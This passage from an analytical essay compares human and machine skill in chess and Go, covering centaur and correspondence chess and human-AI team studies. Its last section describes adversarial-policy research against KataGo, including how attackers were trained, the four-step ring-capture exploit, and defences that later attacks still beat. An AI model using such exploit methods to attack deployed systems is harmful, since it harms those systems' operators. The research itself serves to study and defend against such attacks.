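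Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles. They would miss it less often in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions hard enough for two versions of AlphaZero to disagree. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters' results in real games improved.

Schut and colleagues point out that lessons cannot give a player AlphaZero's computing power. A player can learn that an early queen sacrifice may work, but still has to calculate whether it works in the position on the board. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that engines win at chess mainly through speed, study can improve people's judgement but still leave much of the gap.

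### A century and a half of chess

Chess players have had much longer than Go players to study stronger machines, and records of their games go back much further. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. He explains in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012) that one advantage is a larger sample, since a professional may play only 50 games in a year but makes many decisions in each.

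Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used chess engines to evaluate the available moves in a large set of tournament games. They fitted a formula that links the quality of players' choices to their Elo ratings. The formula can estimate a player's rating from moves alone, even if the player died before Elo ratings existed. They found little or no rating inflation, meaning that players with the same rating in different years played about equally well.

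Paul Morphy was the leading player of the late 1850s, and Wilhelm Steinitz became the first world champion in 1886. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), Regan rates the quality of their moves at under 2500. Carlsen's rating in February 2026 was 2839, so the best players have gained more than 300 points since Morphy's time. An engine rated 3600, the round figure used earlier, would be about 760 points ahead of Carlsen. Even if the comparison between human and engine ratings is off by 200 points, the remaining gap is probably larger than the best players' whole gain since Morphy.

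Most of the human gain came before engines overtook people. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999, and Carlsen's peak was only 31 points higher. Even if ratings in the 1990s were inflated by 50 points, the real gain would be only about 80 points. Engines improved much faster, going from roughly level with Kasparov in 1997 to several hundred points ahead of Carlsen.

World championship matches also show progress. Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren is the most precise World Championship* reports on Mehmet Ismail's Stockfish analysis of every title match from 1886 to 2024. Accuracy generally rose over time, and the 2024 match was the most accurate. Some of this accuracy comes from memory, because players prepare openings with engines and repeat them at the board. A cautious match also looks more accurate than a wild one between the same players.

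### Kasparov against the World

In a consultation game, several people decide together on each move. In 1999 Kasparov played one over the internet against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on its moves. Anatoly Karpov, another former champion, had easily beaten a team of internet voters in 1996. To avoid another easy win, the organisers appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves, set up a discussion forum, and allowed two days for each pair of moves.

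The World played far better this time. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, found a tenth move that no one had played in a recorded game, and it led to a complicated fight. She then collected suggestions and refutations from the forum in a single tree of variations, so people didn't have to repeat one another's work. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

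The game suggests that a well-organised group can play much better than its average member. It's less clear how much the group's size helped, because a few strong players, including a group of Russian grandmasters, contributed many of the ideas, and most voters only had to choose between recommendations. Some members of the World team also used chess programs, and Kasparov consulted two advisers. The World still lost to Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue two years earlier, but one game is too little to rate the team's strength.

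### When voting helps

Suppose 101 people vote between two moves, and each independently picks the better one with probability p. The group chooses correctly if at least 51 of them do, which has probability

P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101.

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101.

| Each voter's accuracy | The group's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 |
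| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 |

A large group of mediocre players can almost always choose correctly by voting, but only on decisions that its members get right more often than not. If they tend to prefer the worse move, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it.

Chess players' errors are also not independent. Players read the same books and learn the same principles, so they often make the same mistakes in the same positions. Suppose the usual principles favor the better move in three quarters of positions, and each voter finds it 70% of the time in those. In the other quarter the principles favor a worse move, and each voter finds the better one only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the group is almost always right in the first kind of position and almost always wrong in the second. Its accuracy is therefore about 75%, rather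 than the 98% it would have if errors were independent, and adding more voters would not raise it.

Taking a vote among players may not help in the positions where machines have most to teach people. In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's pieces are gathered near a weakened black king. They expect most players to continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Strong players would probably vote for the capture.

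With more than two moves to choose from, a group can vote for the best move even if most of its members are wrong. If 30% of voters find the best move and the others split evenly between seven alternatives, the best move wins easily. But if 40% choose the same natural mistake, the best move loses. Shared training makes people more likely to make the same mistake.

People can divide the analysis between them instead of just voting, as Krush's tree allowed the World to do. But matching an engine's calculation this way would take an enormous number of people. If 50,000 people each examined a new position every ten seconds for 18 hours, without duplicating any work, they would cover 324 million positions. An engine that examines five million positions a second, a round figure for illustration, would need about 65 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the engine's advantage because people choose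 more carefully which positions to examine, but it also assumes perfect coordination, which no real group would achieve.

There seems to be no published test of a large, well-organised group against a current engine in which the humans could not use computers. A group of grandmasters with several days for each move would probably play better than any one of them does in a tournament, and might draw many games from the normal starting position. To show that the group had caught up, the organisers would also need games from openings that favour one side, because fewer of those games end in draws.

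## Teams of people and machines

Some contests let every player consult an engine on every move. Chess players call this human-machine team a centaur. A centaur can always match its engine by copying its moves, so these contests are evidence about closure only if they show whether the person improves on the engine's own moves.

### Freestyle chess

In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Garry Kasparov describes an early experiment in playing chess with computer help. In 1998 he played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, and each player used a PC running the chess program of his choice. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but the León match ended 3–3. He concluded that the programs had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but an engine that catches both players'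 blunders removes one of the main differences between them.

Freestyle tournaments let people enter in teams, with as many computers as they liked. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered one held by the chess site Playchess in 2005, but two American amateurs using three computers at once won it. Kasparov credits their skill in getting the computers to look very deeply into positions. He also writes that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He concludes that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

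The amateurs' win is good evidence that the best chess player does not always make the best centaur, but weaker evidence for Kasparov's general rule. Some team had to win, and in a large field luck helps decide which. Kasparov also called the winners' process better after they had won. Nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs, so the hardware and choice of programs may explain part of the result.

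The economist Tyler Cowen says in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that people in these teams mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgement. Engines later became so strong that having a person choose no longer made sense, and programs can now do the choosing. Cowen quotes a report on the researcher Zahavy, whose team combined up to ten systems with different strategies, so that another could take over when one got stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone. A better process can therefore improve an engine's play without any person in the team.

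### Comparing freestyle games with engines' games

Kenneth Regan, the computer scientist who rates players by the quality of their moves, tested centaurs on a larger scale in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, which gave Regan 850 performances of at least 100 moves each. He compared them with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years, half from international computer championships and half from long matches run by CEGT, an engine-testing group.

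Regan had Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, analyse every game to a fixed depth. He then ranked the performances in three ways:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice
- the average error per move, as Stockfish judged it
- the average error after scaling, which counts an error for less when one side is already well ahead

If centaurs and engines had played equally well, each would have filled about half of the top places. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for matching moves, including eight of the top ten. They took slightly fewer than half on the two error measures, because the CEGT engines did well on those.

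Agreement with Stockfish is a weaker sign of good play than the error measures. A team that consults several engines will often choose a move that most of them rate highly, and Stockfish is likely to choose it too. A player can also match Stockfish's move often and still make a few serious mistakes. Centaurs and engines were about level on the error measures, but the CEGT games had longer time limits than the freestyle games, which probably helped the engines.

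Regan's earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3, and many of the freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka, so he repeated the analysis with Stockfish, a newer program from a different family. Stockfish spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, much less than the players had. Regan argues that such an analysis can still compare the overall quality of play, just as someone can use a net to compare how many particles are in two bodies of water even if most slip through.

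Counting places at the top of a list is also a crude method, because a performance based on few moves is more likely to land near the top or bottom by luck. Regan gives no averages or margins of error for the two groups, and the teams and engines used different computers. The study makes it plausible that centaurs were at least competitive with engines until 2008, but it doesn't isolate what the people added.

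### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and play from home. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, so its championships have become the longest-running contest between centaurs, which are teams of a person and a machine.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, describes how he works with a chess engine. He plays out the engine's suggestions, judges the resulting positions, then goes back and has the engine analyze his own ideas and moves that neither of them had considered. He keeps notes on candidate moves sorted by piece, and does not always choose the one with the highest evaluation. Morrow says that someone who just copies a powerful engine can reach a decent rating but not the top. He had used the same computer since 2008, which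 suggests that hardware was not the only thing that mattered in 2018.

Ability at ordinary chess may matter less when people play in teams with computers. A reader commented under Nastasio's interview that Anson Williams, one of the best centaurs, was rated only 1600. If so, the useful skill is closer to running an investigation than to finding good moves at the board.

The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, played from 2020 to 2022. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives examples of how people used to beat opponents who had engines. In a 2017 game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards played a new twelfth move he had prepared beforehand. It seemed to lose a piece until the analysis reached a bishop sacrifice four moves later. Edwards describes the move as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer.

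Such wins became much rarer once engines used neural networks. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In his game against Sergey Osipov, he followed a plan that he believed was too long for an engine to find. He wanted Black to advance a pawn step by step until White's pieces could break through elsewhere. He took 37 moves to get the pawn to the first square he needed. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and after 50 such moves a player may claim a draw. Edwards tried another plan and drew after 119 moves. The game shows that a person could still direct an engine towards a distant goal, but it does not show that doing so won games.

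### What do all the draws show?

The Correspondence Chess League of America, or CCLA, has counted the results of every world championship final up to the 32nd.

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
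| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |

The drop after the 30th final is partly misleading. One player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final, leaving at most four decisive results in the 120 games among the other 16 players.

The federation's tables show the same trend in the champions' scores. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th title with six wins and ten draws (ICCF, *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*). Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with three wins and thirteen draws (ICCF, *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*).

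A participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted the results of two later finals. At that point the 33rd had 126 draws and no decisive games, and the 34th, which had only recently begun, had 13 draws. Ten players eventually shared the 33rd title. If every game had been drawn, all the players would have tied, so some of the games that finished after the count probably had a winner, by play or by default.

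The same participant concludes that people no longer make a difference at this level. The few decisive games seem to support this. In one recent qualifying game, Black lost after a move that even a weak engine rejects almost at once, and the participant blames a person for interfering with the engine. Another participant replies that human guidance is still essential, especially in the opening, where the important consequences lie too far ahead for an engine to calculate. In this second participant's view, finalists draw because they have reached perfect play, and the weaker events below the final still produce winners.

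Draws can hide differences in skill between centaurs, as they do between engines, so neither conclusion follows from them. A person could improve many of the engine's moves or none, and the results might look the same.

The draws show that avoiding defeat with an engine doesn't take exceptional talent. In a semifinal of the 23rd World Cup, according to ICCF, nine players rated between 2287 and 2438, well below Dronov's 2676, drew 35 of their 36 games. They played one another rather than the finalists, so their results don't show whether a better operator could have beaten them.

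### The missing experiment

The direct test would be a match between a skilled operator with an engine and the same engine playing its own first choice on every move. There seems to be no published match like this with a current engine. Both sides would need equal hardware and computing time. To avoid a long run of draws, they would also need to start from openings that favour one side, playing each opening once with each colour.

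The number of games needed to detect a person's contribution depends on its size. If half the games are draws, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. An operator who adds 50 rating points has an expected score of 0.571, and that advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 100 games. An operator who adds 10 points has an expected score of 0.514 and would need about 2,400 games. The 136 games of the 30th world championship final took two years, so a test at correspondence speed could detect a large contribution but would probably miss a small one.

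A participant in *ELO rating* suggests an easier version of the experiment: enter ICCF events and play whatever Stockfish chooses after three minutes. He expects every game to end in a draw, and says he knows nobody who could be bothered to try it. If he is right about the draws, Stockfish can avoid losing at correspondence chess without human help. The experiment would still not show whether a good operator could beat the engine playing alone from a less balanced opening.

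### When an override helps

A person who overrides a machine replaces its choice with their own. Let s be the share of moves the person overrides. Let h be the person's accuracy on those moves, and m the accuracy the machine would have had on them. The change in the team's accuracy is

s(h − m).

Suppose a person overrides 5% of an engine's moves. If the person is right on 70% of those moves and the engine would have been right on 90%, the team's accuracy changes by 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.01, a loss of one percentage point. If the person instead overrides moves on which the engine is right 50% of the time, the same 70% accuracy produces a gain of one point. A person who is much worse than the engine overall can therefore still help, but only by recognising where the engine is likely to be wrong.

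As the machine improves, it becomes harder for a person to improve on its decisions. Suppose each decision is between two moves, one of them right, and the person chooses correctly 70% of the time, with errors independent of the machine's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the machine is right 90% of the time, only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of decisions, and only the person is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The machine is therefore right in almost four disagreements for every one in which the person is right.

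| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements the machine wins for each one the person wins |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 3.9 |
| 99% | 42 |

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time can override a machine that is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person overrides the machine whenever they disagree, the team is right only 70% of the time. To improve on the machine's accuracy, the person must be more than 42 times as likely to override it when they are right as when they are wrong, and people rarely recognize their own mistakes that reliably.

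Good correspondence players avoid much of this problem because they can have the engine check their own ideas before choosing a move. If the engine refutes a bad idea, they lose only some computing time. Edwards's new move against Lobanov passed such a check. The formula for overrides can therefore understate what a careful operator adds, though the check is less useful when the point of a plan lies beyond the engine's search depth.

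### Experiments outside chess

Many experiments with human-machine teams on other tasks include the comparison that is missing in chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Vaccaro and her colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A positive g means the team did better.

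| Comparison | Average g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI help, but when the AI alone outperformed people alone, it also outperformed the team on average. In one set of experiments with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time, the team did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

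Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The override formula fits this explanation. On the hotel reviews, adding people lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. If they overrode it on 20% of the reviews, they must have been 20 points less accurate than the AI on those reviews. Each review was either real or fake, so they would have been right on 40% of the overridden reviews and the AI on 60%. With the birds, people raised the AI's score by 17 points, so they must have overridden it mainly where it was wrong.

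Teams averaged −0.27 against the better of the person or the machine working alone when the task was to choose between fixed options, and +0.19 when it was to create something, such as text or images. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to rule out an average of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was larger than chance would easily explain.

Comparing the team with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the team, because the higher scorer may have been lucky. If people and AI are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of three points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This effect is small when one side is far ahead, so it can't explain much of the loss where the AI was clearly better.

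A more important limit is that in over 95% of the teams, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The results are therefore mostly about people deciding whether to override an AI, and give little evidence about teams that divide the work.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the teams fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.52. This shortfall is somewhat larger than in 2024, but the two ranges overlap, so the difference may be chance. Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall drops to 0.20.

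Teams did better where people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people made only small checks. Mistakes in this work could have affected the averages, though the main pattern matches the earlier analysis of almost entirely different studies.

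### Doctors with language models

Diagnosis is a good test because doctors have expertise that the participants in many other experiments lack. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model could have copied its answers, but they gained only about an eighth of those 16 points.

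Other medical studies differ on how much doctors gain from using language models. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) summarises several of them. McDuff and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with an ordinary search or no search. Brodeur and colleagues found that a newer model, trained for reasoning, outperformed physicians on several tests, including real emergency cases.

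How doctors compare with models depends heavily on which doctors and which models researchers choose. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative models averaged 52.1% accuracy. Expert physicians scored 15.8% higher, while doctors in training were about level with the models. If the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results holds in medicine, the experts should have gained from working with these models, but they might lower the accuracy of a later model that is better than they are.

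Getting written cases right is also only part of a doctor's work. A written case already contains the findings that someone judged important, but in a clinic the doctor has to decide what to ask and examine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), an article on how people talk about medical AI, recommends comparing the AI alone, people alone and the two together, and measuring patient outcomes where relevant.

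### Forecasts from centaur chess

In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov's timeline for chess, in which people dominated for thousands of years, machines competed weakly for a few decades, the two sides struggled for a few years, and machines will be better forever after. Kasparov calls the period of competition between people and machines "a tiny dot". The history of centaurs suggests a similar forecast for teams of people and machines, in which people will add to what machines can do alone for a short time after losing to them, and then add nothing.

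Edwards applies the history of correspondence chess to other jobs. He calls the game a canary in the coal mine and predicts that accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers, among others, will find their professions under stress within a decade.

Even in chess, nobody knows when people stopped adding anything to the machines' play, or whether they have, because nobody has published the experiment that would settle it. The amateurs won at Playchess eight years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, and Edwards surprised Lobanov with his new move twenty years after that loss. A forecaster could use this history to defend an estimate of either eight years or more than twenty for how long people remained useful after the loss.

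In chess, the person and the engine both see the whole board, but in other work the person may have information the machine lacks, which affects the override formula. A doctor may learn in conversation that a patient has stopped taking a prescribed drug, while a model given only the medical record would base its diagnosis on the patient still taking it. If this happens in 5% of cases, and the doctor is right in 90% of them and the model in 50%, the doctor's overrides in those cases add two percentage points to overall accuracy. This can be true even if the model is far better at diagnosis from the same facts. The advantage lasts only until someone gives the model the missing information.

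The period in which people can usefully help a machine could also be shorter in other jobs than it was in chess. In the table of disagreements above, a person with 70% accuracy has a fair chance of improving the results of a machine with 75% accuracy, but almost no chance of improving those of a machine with 99%. If a machine in another job improves much faster than chess engines did, it will move between those levels sooner, and people will have less time to learn where it goes wrong.

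People can keep working with machines after they have stopped improving the results. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. A hospital may have to keep a doctor in charge of diagnosis even if the doctor's overrides make diagnoses slightly less accurate, so joint work there could continue for many years after it stops improving accuracy.

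## Experiments in which weaker players beat superhuman Go programs

A person who cannot improve on an engine's moves may still beat it by steering the game into positions that the engine evaluates incorrectly. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that wins almost all its games against KataGo but loses to beginners (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

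### Training a program against one opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacking program against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. They trained the attacker only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

To look ahead, the attacker had to predict KataGo's replies, and it used KataGo's own neural network to do so. Wang and colleagues let it run this network on any position but not read the network's weights. KataGo is open-source, so anyone can run its network in the same way.

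The attacker began with random moves and would have lost every game to the strongest version of the Go program, so it first played early versions that did not search ahead. Once it won often enough (at first more than half its games, later three quarters), the researchers gave it a stronger opponent.

The first attack exploited a scoring rule for computer Go. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. But it mostly failed once KataGo searched even a little, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it in all 1,000 test games.

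Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. The new attacker also beat the original KataGo, as the table shows. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a deeper search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

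Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any person beyond 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and the attacker used only 600. Search clearly helps KataGo, though the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made a losing move with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

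Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A version of the attacker with little more than half of this training already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's liberties. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker places a small group that looks as good as dead.
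2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

A person in KataGo's place could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it in time. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could have saved it until move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

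David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that its network passes information along connected stones without detecting when the information has gone all the way round a ring. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. When Wang and colleagues broke the ring in some positions by changing one or two stones, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the score and the best move stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the ring causes the mistake, though it does not prove Wu's explanation. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's self-play had provided few examples to learn from.

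The attacker plays badly against people from its first moves, and they lack the flaw it exploits in KataGo. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. It was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

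### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. The American Go Association passes on the Financial Times's description of him as one level below the top amateur ranking. *Human games*, the project's online record, lists his results, all without computer help during play:

- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the other game he captured the ring but was too far behind elsewhere.
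- He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.
- He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.
- He beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

Pelrine relied on a machine to find the method. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. The attacking program played about a million training games, which would take a person about 340 years at eight one-hour games a day.

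People needed much less help once they knew about the flaw. Pelrine, quoted by Mezha.Media, said the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Online players also found new kinds of ring. Other players have used the method against several Go programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Wide access to one program was therefore enough to find a flaw in others that outsiders could not inspect.

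These games are evidence that people can still beat a superhuman program, but also that they did so only after a machine had shown them how. They are not evidence that people could never have found the method themselves. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row at Dota 2 apparently had no attacking program to guide it.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had chosen by hand. Within months, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version that searched before moving. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half the original compute, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, which shows how closely such an attack depends on the version it targets.

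In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether stronger defences would last. They started with later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for a year or more.

For a second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained against. The final version was about 107 rating points weaker than the original in ordinary play, but still far better than any person.

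The third defence was a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, which might explain why it loses track of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer by self-play to about the level of the best professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals.

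They then trained new attackers against all three.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power for training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
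| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of ring. The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and because the figure includes the computing power used for the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took about three quarters as much computing power as training the transformer.

Another attacker exploited a flaw that did not involve rings. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade it. After Wu added examples of this trick to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

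The defences therefore worked well against the attacks used in training, and they increased the computing power needed to develop new ones. One attacker that had not faced the earlier versions won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. This would be difficult because developing attacks takes so much computing power. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences.

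They also propose a standard they call human robustness. A program meets it if nobody can lead it into a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill, taking over at that moment, would reliably avoid. None of the defended programs met it. The standard gives people some advantage, because an all-knowing observer decides when the person takes over, but amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time.

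The results may not apply to current versions of KataGo. Its developers began releasing larger, stronger networks in May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues did not attack those. They cite another group's partly transformer-based network, which handled ring positions better but still misjudged some. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cited the attacks on KataGo as an example of faults in Go programs.

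### What a rating leaves out

Elo ratings assume that strength is roughly transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. The attacker's results violate this assumption, because it beats KataGo but loses to beginners, whom KataGo beats.

The rating formula shows how badly the assumption fails here. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620 points.

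Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original KataGo, with 4,096 visits, has a rating of about 5,120 on a scale where the highest human rating ever is 3,877. The attacker's rating would then be about 5,740, nearly 1,900 points above the human record. Giving each player a single rating cannot account for these results.

Ratings also average over the opponents a player meets, whereas worst-case strength is how well a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against people who know its flaw. It wins 99.8% of its games overall if one opponent in a thousand knows the flaw, and 90% if one in ten does, but its worst-case win rate is 3% in both cases.

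A program can have both kinds of strength, as the poker program Cepheus does. Bowling and colleagues could calculate Cepheus's worst case, but an attack on a Go program shows only that the program's worst case is at least as bad as that attack's result.

Improving a program's average play may not improve its worst case. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer throughout its training and found that it became vulnerable to ring attacks early on. As it grew stronger in ordinary games, the vulnerability showed no sign of decreasing.

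### What the attacks change in the argument from games

The claim that there is headroom above human play still holds, because people who lose to a machine from a fair start have made mistakes, even if the machine won by exploiting a quirk. The machine also falls well short of perfect play, since it lost to Pelrine with a nine-stone head start and a perfect player would not have.

A win over one opponent is weaker evidence of general skill at the game than wins over many. A machine that could beat only the world champion might, like the attacker, be specialized against a single opponent. The top Go programs beat strong players of every style in ordinary play, so the reach claim is true of their average strength, but it may be false of their worst case.

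Pelrine's games refute the closure claim in the sense that people cannot win, for the programs he played, but it still holds that people cannot play as well in general. Shin Jin-seo took his two extra stones against KataGo years after the ring method became public.

The experiments also do not show that people's worst-case play is better than machines'. Nobody can search for a human champion's weaknesses by playing a million games against them, because people tire and learn from defeats. Leela was trained to play chess with pieces missing, which is a mild version of such an attack on people, and it worked well against grandmasters. People avoid the ring trap, but a comparable search might find traps that they fall into.

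How much a program's weaknesses matter depends on whether someone can choose the situations it faces. A weather forecasting program has no opponent looking for its mistakes, so its average accuracy is a reasonable guide to its performance. Wang and colleagues worry more about systems such as automated financial traders, where a rival could repeatedly profit from the same mistake.

### Chess engines and other systems

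Wang and colleagues tested only Go programs, and they accept that these may be unusually vulnerable. Training an attacker in the same way against a fixed copy of Stockfish or Leela would directly test whether chess programs are vulnerable too.

Correspondence chess players have years to look for positions that engines misjudge, yet they now win very few games. This is some indirect evidence that such flaws would be hard to exploit in chess, although their opponents also have people watching for engine mistakes. Even a long record without a successful attack would not rule out an exploitable flaw, since KataGo was public for about three years before anyone exploited its flaw.

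The features these Go programs share may help predict which other systems have similar weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions that its copies also avoid. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, or using methods like those behind DeepNash in Stratego. Neither has been shown to solve the problem in Go. A fixed program is also easier to attack than one that changes after each defeat, because the attacker has more time to learn how to beat it.

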